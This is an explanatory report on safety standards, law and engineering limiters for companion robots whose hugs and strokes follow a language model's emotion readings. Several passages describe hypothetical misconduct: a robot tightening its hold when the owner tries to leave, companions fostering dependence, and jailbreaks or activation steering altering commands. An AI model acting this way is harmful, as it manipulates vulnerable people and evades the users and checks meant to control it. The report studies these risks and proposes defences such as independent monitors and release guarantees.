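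Under these requirements, a language model can still choose movements, but its good behaviour can't count as protection. A DGUV rule for testing factory robots would suit direct coupling well. When testers measure contact forces, they must ignore any limit on force or speed that isn't a certified safety function, either by switching it off or by assuming the worst case, including the greatest force and speed the robot can produce. For a companion robot, a tester following this rule would disregard the tenderness reading, the smoothing and the model's training, and measure the contact forces when the motors receive the worst command that the hardware and certified functions allow.

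A robot strong enough to lift someone out of bed will always fail such a test if the same force limit applies to everything it does. The certified functions would have to change the limit with the task, which requires a reliable way to identify the task in progress. If the language model supplied that information, safety would again depend on the model.

### Humanoids and people who behave unpredictably

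Most of these standards assume that a robot stands still when it stops. *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025) reports the conclusions of a study group at the IEEE, an engineering association. The average humanoid in the group's survey is 163 centimetres tall and weighs 66 kilograms, and nearly all have hard outer surfaces. A robot on two legs needs power to stay upright, so cutting the power can make it fall on someone, and limiting the force of its hands would not prevent this.

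The group also observes that the current standard for collaborative robots does not cover touching and holding people, for example to help someone out of bed. It doubts that extending existing rules will be enough, and recommends a shared way of classifying humanoids, tests of their stability, and guidance on interaction that includes psychological effects. It warns that a lifelike body leads people to expect more understanding than the robot has. This is a particular concern for a robot with an emotional face, because a user may take its expression as a sign that it has noticed their discomfort.

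Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher at South Korea's Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, criticises the revision of ISO 13482 for setting no binding criteria, test methods or enforcement for hazards that arise between a person and a robot. Lee accepts that ISO recognises hazards such as unpredictable behaviour and wrong autonomous decisions. But in IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026), Lee argues that safety is "not a fixed property of the machine alone", because a robot changes what a person does, which changes what the robot perceives and does next.

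The feedback loop between grip and arousal illustrates Lee's point, because its stability depended on the person as well as the robot. Lee also asks whose gait and whose tolerance for risk will set the baseline, and says that older adults, often the main intended users, are not systematically represented in the groups that write the standard.

The 2014 edition of ISO's safety standard for personal care robots already tells makers to consider unexpected movements by people and differences in their physical condition. A companion ISO document describes test methods for these robots, but the maker decides which tests to run and with what settings, and may substitute others.

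The practical argument for leaving makers this freedom is that one standard has to cover a walking aid, a wearable suit and a robot that carries drinks, and a single number or test would fit some of them badly. The argument is weaker for a narrow group of machines, such as robots that hold people. For these, a committee could reasonably require trials with frail volunteers and a minimum test of what happens when someone pulls away. A fixed cap on force would also reduce the harm from a bad loop without anyone having to model the relationship.

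New humanoid standards will take some time to cover personal care in the home. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, at the committee stage, covers robots that balance actively but only in industrial settings. Novanta, a supplier that takes part in the work, says in *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built* that the work began in July 2025 and should take three years. A separate working group that surveyed experts for HRI4Humanoids' *Towards Standards for Human-Robot Interaction for Humanoid Robots* wants to standardise terms and specifications for social behaviour, including touch and distance.

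Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) describes a draft government guideline that would produce those standards by 2028. They would cover testing, safety, ethical requirements and assessments of social impact, but Xinhua's account doesn't mention limits on how robots touch people.

### What EU law will require from January 2027

The EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, addresses the problems of a robot that touches people more directly than most standards do. When people and machines share a space or interact, makers will have to prevent dangerous contact with moving parts and address psychological stress the interaction may cause. Where relevant, a machine with some autonomy will have to respond to people appropriately, in words or through gestures, expressions and movement, and communicate what it is about to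 do in a way they can understand.

An affective readout would make that last duty hard to meet. A robot that moves its hand according to the hidden state for the current token has no plan to announce. It could say "I'm going to hold your hand" before starting, but not how hard it would be holding on ten words later. If its force were limited to a fixed range, it could tell the person that range in advance and stay within it.

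The regulation also has rules for machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic". Such a machine must not act beyond its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at all times. When software performs safety functions, makers must record data on its safety-related decisions and keep the data for a year. If a safety function relies on self-evolving machine learning, an outside body must assess it before sale.

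It isn't obvious which companion robots these rules cover. A robot that learns from the touches its owner accepts changes its behaviour through use, even if its language model has fixed weights. Its maker could argue that nothing evolves, because the weights don't change after the factory. Counting the learned behaviour as evolution fits the purpose of the rules better, because the owner ends up with a robot that nobody tested in that form.

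The regulation may not cover some home robots, because it excludes household appliances that fall under EU rules for electrical or radio equipment. A maker would have to establish whether a companion robot counts as such an appliance. The draft revision of ISO 13482 includes an annex that matches its clauses to the regulation's requirements, so following the revised standard could become the usual way for makers of service robots to show that they comply. The draft still lets the manufacturer decide what contact is allowed.

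## Standards and laws on machines that simulate emotion

A robot can stay within every force limit and still harm someone through the feelings it displays. For example, a companion robot might read an "affection" value from its language model's hidden states and hug its owner more tightly as the value rises. The owner may believe that the robot loves them, come to depend on it, or put up with a hug because pulling away seems unkind. Anyone who obtains the robot's records could also see when the owner was upset or aroused.

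Machinery law mentions psychological stress but deals mainly with physical danger. Some voluntary standards and several recent laws address displayed emotion more directly. Most of them concern chatbots or software that reads faces, so applying them to a robot's hug takes some interpretation.

### Emulated empathy under IEEE 7014

IEEE's *Standard for Ethical Considerations in Emulated Empathy* (IEEE 7014-2024) is current and free to read. It is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. IEEE says it covers systems that can identify, quantify, respond to or simulate emotions and other mental states. Because simulating emotion is enough, the scope includes the hugging robot even if the robot never tries to detect its owner's feelings. But *Is Deception in Emulated Empathy Innately Bad?* (Bakir and McStay, 2024) describes the standard as mainly about biometric systems, such as software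 that labels facial expressions.

The working group's chair described the main themes of the unfinished draft in IEEE's *How do you feel about machines that can read your emotions?* The themes included meaningful consent, limits on the use of intimate data, and attention to cultural differences. Makers would also have to explain how and why a system selects emotional data, models emotional states and acts on the results.

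That explanation would be awkward for the maker of the hugging robot. If the robot used a readout like Emo-H2A's, an honest explanation would be that the arms tighten when the model scores affectionate words higher than cold ones for its next word. Few owners would call that affection, so the name of the value is misleading.

The newer IEEE 7014.1-2026, *Approved Draft Recommended Practice for Ethical Considerations of Emulated Empathy* (2026), is more relevant to companion robots because it applies to general-purpose AI marketed as companions, assistants and the like. IEEE approved it in February 2026 and published it in June. It is also voluntary. As a recommended practice, it sets out what makers should do, whereas an IEEE standard can set requirements for anyone claiming to follow it.

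McStay, who chaired the group behind the standard, explains in *Intimate Functionality* (2026) that it distinguishes two kinds of empathy. Weak empathy means sensing and responding to someone's emotional state, and strong empathy adds feeling and responsibility. Emulated empathy is only the weak kind but looks like the strong kind. Among other remedies, makers should explain this when someone starts using the system, repeat it in long sessions, flag simulated support in the interface, and watch for early signs of dependency.

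The flag is harder to provide in a hug than on a screen. An owner with their face against the robot's shoulder can't see a warning light, and a spoken disclaimer would spoil the comfort while the robot was still holding them. The robot would have to give the flag before the hug. The document's section on intimate and sexual interaction also covers consent and age verification. According to Emotional AI Lab's *The first ethical standard for AI companions*, makers should protect intimate data too, including emotional and biometric signals. An "affection" value recorded during sex would be intimate data by any reasonable reading, even though it describes the model's activations.

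### An embrace as an ethical hazard under BS 8611

BS 8611, a British guide to robot ethics, gives designers a procedure. BSI withdrew the 2016 edition in March 2023 and replaced it with a revised one, *BS 8611:2023* (2023). The 2023 edition treats psychological and social hazards as ethical hazards and leaves physical safety requirements to other standards. The guide isn't binding. Winfield and Winkle (2020), in *RoboTed*, quote a description of the 2016 edition as guidance, "not a code of practice".

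The designer lists what could harm people's well-being, judges how likely and how serious each harm is, and changes the design to reduce the risk. The 2016 edition included a starting list of 20 hazards, including deception, addiction and loss of privacy. Winfield and Winkle assessed an imaginary robot teddy bear that responds to hugs. They rated as medium the risk that a child would think the bear had feelings for her, and proposed that its chatbot should never say things like "I like you" or "Why are you sad?"

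That remedy would fail for a robot whose hug tightens with "affection", because the squeeze conveys "I like you" without words. The table applies the same procedure to the hug, using illustrative entries that don't come from the standard.

| Hazard | How the hug could cause harm | Possible design change |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | The owner takes a tighter squeeze as proof of love | Remove the link between the value and the force |
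| Pressure to consent | The owner stays because the robot seems hurt | Release at the first pull or request, whatever the value |
| Dependence | The owner can't settle without being held | Limit the length of hugs and warn before the battery runs out |
| Loss of privacy | Stored readings reveal intimate moments | Keep records on the robot and delete them after a few hours |

Removing the link would resemble what Winfield and Winkle suggested for a different function, the teddy bear's ability to let parents watch and speak to their child remotely. They judged the risk that parents would rely on it too much so serious that the function should perhaps be removed.

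They also recommend a secure recorder inside the robot that keeps the last few hours of data, so that investigators can work out what caused an accident. For the hugging robot, the recorder would have to store the "affection" readings and the forces. It would probably also need to store the conversation, since nobody could tell from the numbers alone why the affection reading rose. The owner would then have to accept a record of what they said in bed, which is a drawback of letting hidden states control touch. A robot with a fixed hugging force would need to record much less.

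The procedure depends heavily on judgement. Winfield and Winkle point out that there are no agreed measures for hazards such as trusting a robot too much, and they want designers to involve a representative range of users. Without that, a company could complete the whole assessment and rate every risk as low.

### Manipulation, vulnerability and disclosure in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act is binding, and its bans on certain kinds of AI have applied since February 2025. One ban covers AI that uses purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, or techniques that work outside people's awareness. It applies only if the technique distorts someone's behaviour by appreciably weakening their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

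Suppose the hug tightens when the owner tries to leave, and the owner feels guilty and stays. The ban covers effects as well as aims, so the maker couldn't escape it just by denying that it meant to keep people there. But someone would still have to show that the technique was manipulative or deceptive, which is much easier if the maker tuned the hug to lengthen sessions than if the tightening was a by-product of the model.

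They would also have to show significant harm. Twenty more minutes in a hug probably wouldn't be enough. If the same thing happened every night until the owner stopped seeing friends, the case would be much stronger. If the robot's arms were too strong to escape, the owner would not be making a decision, and rules on physical safety would fit better.

Another ban covers AI that exploits a person's vulnerability due to age, disability, or social or economic situation, and it also requires significant harm. A person with dementia would be protected. A healthy 45-year-old who lives alone and is very lonely might not be, although companion robots will appeal to many such people.

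The Act also requires makers to ensure that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. This duty has applied since the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026. EU lawmakers amended the Act this summer, and Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) dates the amendments to 27 July. The amendments postponed several duties, but *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, guidance from Slovenia's communications regulator AKOS, confirms that they did not postpone this one.

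The duty to disclose that a system is a machine adds little protection when the system is a robot, since anyone hugging a machine with silicone skin and audible motors knows what it is. People are more likely to believe mistakenly that the machine feels something. *Feeling Machines* (2025) therefore proposes a duty to notify users repeatedly that the system is artificial and has no consciousness or emotions. McStay reports that New York already requires AI companions to remind users regularly that the AI can't feel human emotion.

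Reminders that AI cannot feel probably help some people. McStay and a colleague surveyed 1,009 British teenagers who use AI companions and found that 77 percent knew this, while almost a quarter did not. Those who knew would learn nothing new from a reminder, and people can find it hard to push a robot away even when they know it feels nothing.

### Does reading the model's emotions count as emotion recognition?

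The AI Act has stricter rules for emotion recognition systems, which it defines as systems whose purpose is to identify or infer people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data. Whether the rules apply to a directly coupled robot depends on this definition. Biometric data is personal data obtained by technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, such as an image of their face.

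A robot that reads its own model's emotion coordinates appears to fall outside this definition, because a model is not a person and its hidden states don't measure anyone's body. The first reason is weaker, because what a maker calls the robot's emotion may in practice be an estimate of the user's. But a robot that works only from text still seems to fall outside the definition, because an estimate based only on the meaning of words doesn't use biometric data.

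Most companion robots will have sensors, which change the answer. The table gives the likely result for several designs, though no court ruling settles these results.

| What determines the hug | Emotion recognition? |
|---|---|
| Hidden states computed from typed words | Probably not |
| Hidden states computed from a transcript of speech | Probably not, if the software uses only the words |
| An emotion inferred from tone of voice or facial expression | Yes |
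| Hidden states of a model that also receives images of the owner's face | Arguable, depending on the purpose |
| Fear inferred from heart rate or tense muscles | Yes |
| A sensor that releases the arms when the owner pulls away | No, because it infers no emotion |
| Pain detected from a wince | Probably not, because the Act's recitals class pain as a physical state |

The camera case is the hardest because the maker could argue that the "affection" value exists to express the robot's character, even though the owner's face helps determine it. That argument should fail if the robot holds sad-looking owners more tightly and the maker advertises that it responds to their mood. UBTECH's claim that its robots recognise subtle emotions would be strong evidence of purpose if the recognition used faces or voices and the company sold the robots in the EU.

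A robot that meets the definition counts as high-risk. Its maker's duties will include managing risks throughout the product's life, keeping logs and providing for human oversight. EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*, an announcement on the website of the EU's diplomatic service, gives the postponed dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products. Organisations that use emotion recognition must already tell the people exposed to it. A care home would have to tell its residents, but a private owner using a robot at home would not have to tell a visitor.

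The Act bans AI that infers people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. This creates another difficulty for care homes, because a robot that scans residents' faces will also scan those of the carers working there. The home might be able to rely on the medical exception for residents, but that exception would be hard to extend to carers, so the software would need to ignore staff.

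The definition also gives makers a bad incentive. A robot that adjusts its grip from its owner's words alone faces fewer rules than one that detects fear in the owner's face. But the robot that relies only on words is more likely to keep holding someone who wants to leave. Makers can avoid part of this problem by using sensors that detect pulling, pressure or stillness without inferring an emotion.

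### Companion AI in China and California

China and California regulate systems that offer companionship, whether or not those systems read anyone's emotions. China's rules, which took effect on 15 July 2026, apply to services that simulate human personality, thinking and communication. Jiang (2026), in *Top cyberspace regulator to regulate AI services that offer emotional interaction*, reports that the rules target sustained emotional interaction. IAPP's *China's new AI rules* traces the rules to concerns about dependence and manipulation, particularly among minors and older adults.

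Providers must assess safety and report to the provincial authorities before launching a service, and again when it reaches certain sizes, according to Latham & Watkins, a law firm. Services for minors can't generate content that might trigger extreme emotional reactions or encourage unsafe behaviour, as Macau Post Daily's *China regulates AI human-like interaction services to protect minors* (2026) reports.

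California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers any "companion chatbot" with a natural language interface that gives human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs. According to Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025), the law applies to anyone who makes a companion chatbot platform available in the state.

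| | China | California |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets protection | The public in mainland China, with special provisions for minors and older people | Users in California, with extra duties towards known minors |
| Main duties | Safety assessments before launch and at 1 million registered or 100,000 monthly users; data security; limits on content for minors | Disclosure where a user could mistake the bot for a person; a protocol for talk of suicide; annual reports |
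| Physical devices | No exclusion in the draft's definition | Included if they can sustain a relationship or are likely to provoke an emotional response |

China's draft rules covered interaction through text, images, audio, video "or other means" (Mayer Brown, 2026), and the last category would naturally include touch. UBTECH's advance orders for its U1 robots are far below the number of users that triggers another assessment. A threshold based on user numbers makes sense for an app, but a robot that can hold someone too tightly is dangerous even if only one is sold.

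California's exclusion for stand-alone devices protects smart speakers more than companion robots. ZwillGen, another law firm, notes that a device loses the exclusion if it sustains relationships or produces output likely to elicit an emotional response. The law would almost certainly cover RealDoll's talking robots, which remember their owners. The Familiar, the bear-like robot that nuzzles people, may fall outside the law because it has no voice and doesn't converse. Evas Doll's moving legs probably fall outside it too, because they obey a fixed list of commands. Since California's test depends on conversation, a silent robot that can press against someone may be subject to fewer requirements than a chat app.

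Neither set of rules, in its scope and main duties, covers how hard or how long a robot may hold someone, though a Chinese safety assessment could include that question. SB 243's protocol covers what the chatbot says, so a robot could refer a suicidal owner to a helpline, as the law intends, while the emotional conversation caused it to tighten its arms around them.

### Whether rules on displayed feeling do more good than harm

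Supporters of these rules can argue that ordinary product safety law misses harms that build up through a relationship. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) suggests that companions may reduce users' autonomy when the relationship has no natural end, when they show anxiety about being left, and when they make people feel protective towards them. The hugging robot could show all three traits through the way it holds people. These links are hypotheses for researchers to test, but waiting for firm proof would expose people who are lonely, ill or unable to leave to the possible harms.

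Competition strengthens the argument, because if longer hugs sell more subscriptions, a company whose robots let go promptly may lose customers to one whose robots don't. McStay argues that the harm comes from design, such as features that prolong use, and that a rule aimed only at sexual content would miss it. In the survey, romance and sex came last among teenagers' reasons for using AI companions, at about 5 percent. Adults who buy a sex robot have different reasons, but they can become dependent in the same way.

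Opponents of SB 243 have a serious complaint that it is vague. Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* warns that compliance may depend on subjective questions, such as when repeated contact becomes a "sustained" relationship. Crowell & Moring's *California's Chatbot Bill May Impose Substantial Compliance Burdens on Many Companies* notes that individuals can sue for at least $1,000 per violation plus legal fees. If a thousand owners each proved one violation, a small robot maker would owe at least $1 million. Even the IEEE 7014 group, in Technology and Society's *Emulated Empathy and Ethics in Action* (2021), worried that guidance too open to interpretation might "lack teeth" or help companies whitewash their products.

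Strict rules could also block devices that help people. Purrble is a small plush toy that simulates anxiety. It vibrates like a racing heartbeat, and the vibration slows when a child strokes it. Its "emotion" is a counter that gains a point for a touch on the back and loses 20 if someone turns the toy upside down. In *Ethical Risk Assessment for Social Robots*, Winfield, van Maris and colleagues cite earlier studies suggesting that children calm themselves by soothing it. A ban on machines that simulate feelings would remove Purrble from sale, and a notice every few minutes that it isn't really frightened would defeat its purpose.

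Bakir and McStay offer a test that is better than a ban. They accept that an empathic AI can be justified in some deception, unless it violates trust, loyalty or the duty to act in the user's interest. Purrble passes fairly easily because the child decides when to pick it up and put it down. A robot that comforts an adult who enjoys the pretence could also pass. A robot fails if it tightens its hold when its owner tries to leave, whatever the owner believes about its feelings.

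A regulator could address that last case without defining affection or intimacy in law, by requiring that no emotional reading of the model or the user delay release or increase the force needed to get free. An engineer could check this by setting the "affection" value to its lowest and highest levels and measuring how hard a padded dummy has to pull before the arms open. This rule would leave the deception and the dependence to the broader laws, but it would give a person in the robot's arms a right that engineers can test before the robot goes on sale.

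## A force and distance limiter outside the model

A robot can guarantee release more easily if release doesn't depend on the language model. An independent limiter is hardware or simple software that caps force, speed or approach whatever the model commands. It has its own sensors, and when the model suggests a stroke or a hug, it passes the command on, weakens it or replaces it. Its limits are set in newtons and metres, unlike guardrails that check plans expressed in words such as "touch". Steering, a jailbreak or a misread emotion can still change what the model commands, but not the maximum force the robot can apply.

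### A trusted controller in reserve

The Simplex architecture is an established way to use a controller that nobody can fully trust. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers first proposed it for testing new, complex controllers on safety-critical systems and for updating controllers while a system is running. It has three parts: a high-performance controller that normally runs the machine but isn't guaranteed to be safe, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that switches between them. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of an aircraft ground-collision avoidance system, in which the safe controller performs a fixed roll-and-pull manoeuvre.

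In a robot that strokes someone's arm, the high-performance controller would be the language model and the software that turns its hidden states into movement. The safe controller could be a short routine that lifts the hand away, and the monitor could compare force, speed and distance with fixed limits. The monitor has to switch to the safe controller before a limit is reached, because the hand takes time to respond. If the limit is 4 newtons, the force is rising by 10 newtons a second and the hand takes a tenth of a second to respond, the monitor must switch at 3 newtons.

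Designers also have to decide what happens after the safe controller takes over. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) explains that in the traditional design the safe controller stays in control forever, and adds a way to return control. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), the monitor also switches back once the system is safe and stable. Switching back automatically suits a vehicle, but the older behaviour is better for touch. A hand that has let go of someone shouldn't take hold again until the person asks, even if the sensor readings look normal.

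The monitor and the safe controller should run on hardware separate from the complex controller. *S3A* (2012) describes a version with both on a dedicated chip, to protect against malware in the complex controller. This separation would also limit what an intruder could do by steering a robot's activations. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) proposes Simplex as the last layer of protection for machines that contain trained models, because testing and verification can't anticipate everything these machines will encounter.

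Simplex normally requires engineers to prove in advance that the safe controller is safe. That would be hard for a hug, because no single movement always frees the person. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that checks during operation can replace this proof. A hugging robot could apply this by tightening its arms only while its software can confirm that they still have room to open. Such a check could detect an arm wedged between the person and a mattress before the person was trapped.

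### Slowing down before the limit

A Simplex monitor switches abruptly from one controller to another. A control barrier function instead corrects a command gradually as the robot nears a limit. The designer chooses a quantity *h* that is positive when the robot is safe and zero at the limit, then requires that

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −α*h*

The left side is how fast *h* is changing, and α is a positive constant. The safety margin can shrink no faster than a rate proportional to what remains of it, so in theory it never falls below zero.

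Suppose a robot's hand must stay at least 5 centimetres from someone's face. The margin is *h* = *d* − 0.05, where *d* is the distance in metres. When the hand approaches at speed *v*, the margin shrinks at the same speed, so the rule becomes *v* ≤ α*h*. With α at 2 per second, the hand may approach at up to 0.5 metres per second when it is 30 centimetres away, up to 0.1 at 10 centimetres, and not at all at 5 centimetres. If the model's output sets the speed at 0.25 metres per second, the filter changes nothing until the hand is 17.5 centimetres away.

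If the person leans towards the hand at speed *w*, the rule becomes *v* ≤ α*h* − *w*. When the person is 10 centimetres away and leaning in at 0.3 metres per second, the highest permitted speed is −0.2 metres per second, so the hand has to back away. A filter that ignores the person's movement would still let the hand advance.

A real arm moves in several directions at once, so the filter solves a small optimisation problem at every step. It looks for the command *u* that is closest to the model's command and still satisfies the inequality:

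minimise |*u* − *u*model|² subject to d*h*/d*t* ≥ −α*h*

A distance limit is useful for keeping a robot's hand away from a face, but stroking an arm requires contact. *Contact-Aware Safety in Soft Robots Using High-Order Control Barrier and Lyapunov Functions* (2025) notes that rules against contact can block real collaboration, and instead describes a barrier that keeps the contact force below a maximum. In its simplest form, *h* is the maximum force minus the current force. Work on deliberate contact is fairly new. *Control Barrier Functions Solved with Hierarchical Quadratic Programming* (2026) notes that earlier barrier functions did not include safety measures for continuous physical interaction, such as rehabilitation.

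A limiter can also cap the kinetic energy of the arm, which doesn't require a precise model of the contact. *ContactRL* (2025) does this to keep contact forces below 50 newtons, which would still be far too much for a caress. *Safe and Effective Physical Human-Robot Interaction via Directional Kinetic Energy Limitation* (Zanella, Roozing and Califano, 2026) limits only the energy of movement towards the expected contact. In its experiments, the end of the arm reached about four times the peak speed it reached under a limit on total energy with the same budget. For a companion robot, the more important benefit is that the limit doesn't slow the hand's retreat.

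### Safety filters on vision-language-action models

Several teams have placed a filter between a vision-language-action model (VLA) and the robot's motors. *VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses a separate vision-language model to name the obstacle most likely to be in the way. A detector finds that object in the camera image, and the system uses depth measurements to fit an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere, around it. A second ellipsoid encloses the robot's gripper, and a barrier function keeps the two apart. The VLA needs no retraining.

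*Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) extends this design with five ellipsoids along the gripper, wrist and forearm, and tracks the obstacle as it moves. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) tested a filter like VLSA's on a real arm whose direct path was always blocked. The filter in *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2025) instead leaves the arm on its intended path and brakes when a person might be in the way.

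The table shows results without and with each filter. The first two rows come from simulations.

| Test | Unsafe runs (%) | Completed tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Obstacles on or near the path (Hu and colleagues) | 82.9 → 31.1 | 57.8 → 67.5 |
| Still and moving hazards (Agarwal) | 65.6 → 27.3 | 62.9 → 61.4 |
| Real arm putting a sponge in a basket (Huang and colleagues) | 100 → 0 | 30 → 5 |
| Real arm in tasks shared with people (Römer and colleagues) | 100 → 0 | 79 → 80 |

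A run counts as unsafe if it includes a collision (first three rows) or breaches any contact or energy limit (last row). Hu and colleagues used π0.5, one of the VLAs from the steering experiments, in 1,600 simulated runs of household tasks with everyday objects in the way. Their filter improved task success partly because without it the arm often knocked over an obstacle that then hid the target. The filter added 0.356 milliseconds per step, about 1/47 of the time the VLA needed, so delay does not justify leaving such a filter out.

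The robot still collided in almost a third of runs with the filter on. The filter is proven to prevent collisions only if the system has found the right obstacle and enclosed all of it. Hu and colleagues attribute the remaining collisions mainly to obstacles that the system misidentified, misplaced or modelled as too small, and some to parts of the arm that the filter didn't cover.

VLSA would probably find people harder to avoid than milk cartons. It guards against collisions with only one object at a time, so it could overlook a second person in the room. To remove stray points, it also discards the 20% of depth measurements farthest from the object's centre. If the object were a person lying in bed, the discarded measurements might include their hands and feet.

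Old position estimates also weaken the limiter. In Agarwal's tests, a filter with a fixed estimate lost nearly three-quarters of its benefit when the obstacle had moved by 5 centimetres, and someone turning over in bed moves much farther. Tracking helps, and on a small physical arm the full system reduced runs with contact from 11 of 16 to 3 of 16. But when the software finds no command that satisfies every constraint, it carries out the VLA's original command, whereas a robot that touches people should let go.

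The filter in *HazardArena* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) deals with meaning rather than distance. The paper pairs tasks that need the same movement but differ in safety, such as handing a baby a toy or a knife. After training on only the safe versions, π0 completed 46.0 percent of the safe tasks and 39.6 percent of the dangerous ones on a real arm. It had learned the movements, but its training hadn't taught it when not to make them.

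The safety layer, which Taheri and colleagues call the Safety Option Layer, uses a separate vision-language model to check whether to allow the next action. If the action fails the check, the layer replaces it with a command to hold still, and can also open the gripper. The best-tested version flagged 77 percent of dangerous cases, averaged across seven types of hazard, and wrongly flagged 10 percent of safe ones. It flagged 93 percent of dangers to people but none of the cases involving property, such as throwing away valuables. Chen and colleagues report how often the layer flagged danger, but not how many dangerous tasks the arm completed with the layer switched on.

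Each query took about three seconds, so the software repeats it only about every 20 steps and uses the last answer in between. In three seconds, a hand moving at 0.25 metres per second travels 75 centimetres. The layer could help decide whether a robot should start a task, but it is too slow to control contact. It also depends heavily on words, and with only the image, the same model caught 24 percent of dangerous cases. That would be a problem for touch, because wanted and unwanted contact can look alike on camera.

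### A stroking hand that gets stuck

The following example is illustrative, and all its numbers are invented. A robot strokes someone's forearm with a force of

*F* = 2 + 3*a* newtons

where *a* is an arousal reading from −1 to 1. The hand presses with 2 newtons at a reading of 0 and with 5 at a reading of 1. At −1 the formula gives −1 newton, which is meaningless for a stroke. The controller might lift the hand away, or pull the arm upwards if the fingers are around it. Clipping the force at zero removes that possibility.

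The designer then adds three more limits:

- The force may never exceed 4 newtons, which affects any reading above about 0.67.
- The force may rise by at most 1 newton per second, but it may fall at any speed.
- After 10 seconds above 3 newtons, the hand lifts off and stays off until the person asks for it again.

Suppose a software fault makes the reading jump from 0 to 1 and stay there. The table shows the force in newtons as the designer adds each limit.

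| Seconds after the jump | No limits | Clip at zero and 4 N cap | Rate limit added | Time limit added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 10 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 12 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

The cap prevents the highest forces, and the rate limit gives the person two seconds to notice that the hand is pressing harder. Only the time limit ends the contact. The hand must then wait for a new request, because otherwise it would keep coming back to press for another 10 seconds.

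These limits still would not catch a reading stuck at 0.3, because the force would be only 2.9 newtons. The hand would keep rubbing the same skin until someone stopped it, so the limiter also needs a maximum time for light contact.

The cap has to apply to the measured force, because the force the model requests may be quite different. Suppose the sensor in the hand fails and reports zero. The force controller will press harder and harder to reach its target of 2 newtons, and a limiter that uses the same sensor won't detect the excess force. The limiter needs a second sensor, and a motor too weak to hurt anyone would be better still. The gain limit planned for Emo-H2A's face would reduce the 3 in the formula, but it wouldn't help with this fault.

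The hand also has to reach the arm safely. Suppose it approaches at 0.25 metres per second, the sensors and software take 0.1 seconds to react, and the motors slow the hand by 1 metre per second every second. The stopping distance is

*v* × delay + *v*² / (2 × braking) = 0.25 × 0.1 + 0.25² / 2 = 0.056 metres

or about 5.6 centimetres. The hand takes 0.35 seconds to stop. If the person leans towards it at 0.5 metres per second during that time, they cover another 17.5 centimetres, so the limiter would have to react when they were still 23 centimetres apart. The person's movement accounts for most of that distance, and better brakes can do little about it. Slowing to 5 centimetres per second before contact reduces the robot's own stopping distance to about 6 millimetres.

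Delay can also cause a barrier function that works in theory to fail. With α at 10 per second, the value Hu and colleagues used, the filter would start to slow this hand only 2.5 centimetres before the limit. The hand covers that distance during the 0.1-second delay, so it would reach the limit at full speed. With α at 2 per second, slowing would start 12.5 centimetres before the limit, so the hand would still have 10 centimetres left after the delay.

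### What force and distance do not reveal

A limiter can keep a touch at 2 newtons, but a force sensor gives the same reading whether the touch is on the shoulder or the inside of the thigh. To restrict where the robot touches, the limiter needs the position of each body part. That usually requires a camera and a trained model to interpret the image, which brings back some of the errors the limiter was meant to avoid. A simpler solution is mechanical, such as an arm too short to reach the person's throat from its mount.

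Even a touch in the right place may be unwanted. The most worrying case is a person who is too frightened to move or speak, because their force readings may be much the same as those of someone who is relaxed and enjoying the touch. A person with dementia may not understand what is touching them or know that they can make it stop.

The robot should therefore stop when someone pulls away, but it shouldn't continue just because they keep still. For touch that isn't essential to someone's care, the robot could require a continuing sign of agreement, such as a light grip on a soft handle. Letting go would end the touch, and so would a hard squeeze, because frightened people may clench their hands. Some industrial robots have a three-position switch that works this way. If someone can't reliably use such a control, the robot should offer affectionate touch only when a person who knows them well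 is present.

### Getting out of an embrace

HuggieBot, a hugging robot, can detect that someone wants to leave a hug. *The Six Hug Commandments* (Block, Christen and colleagues, 2021) describes version 2.0, which has an inflatable chest and two padded arms. A sensor in the chest's back chamber detects the pressure of the user's hands, and the robot lets go when that pressure drops. It also lets go when the user pushes back against its arms hard enough to produce a torque, or turning force, above 20 newton metres at a shoulder or elbow joint.

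Thirty-two volunteers exchanged more than 850 hugs with the robot and consistently rated it as very safe. But they were between 21 and 60 years old, had chosen to take part in a study of a hugging robot, and learned beforehand how to end a hug. A person whose arms are pinned at their sides can't use the first signal, because their hands never press on the robot's back. The second signal requires 20 newton metres of torque. Someone pushing on the robot's arm 40 centimetres from the joint would need to apply 50 newtons, about the weight of 5 kilograms, and a frail person held close might not manage that.

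A lower threshold would help, but it would also end more hugs by accident. Ending a hug early is a minor problem, because disappointment is much better than being trapped. Some volunteers were disappointed when a timed hug ended early, and one remarked that the robot "didn't want to hug me!"

The separate safe phrase and stop button that sexual role-play requires would help in any hug. The phrase should work without a wake word and in every language the person uses. A plain "stop" should also work during role-play, unless the person has chosen a different safe word. A second button on the outside of the robot would let someone else end the hug.

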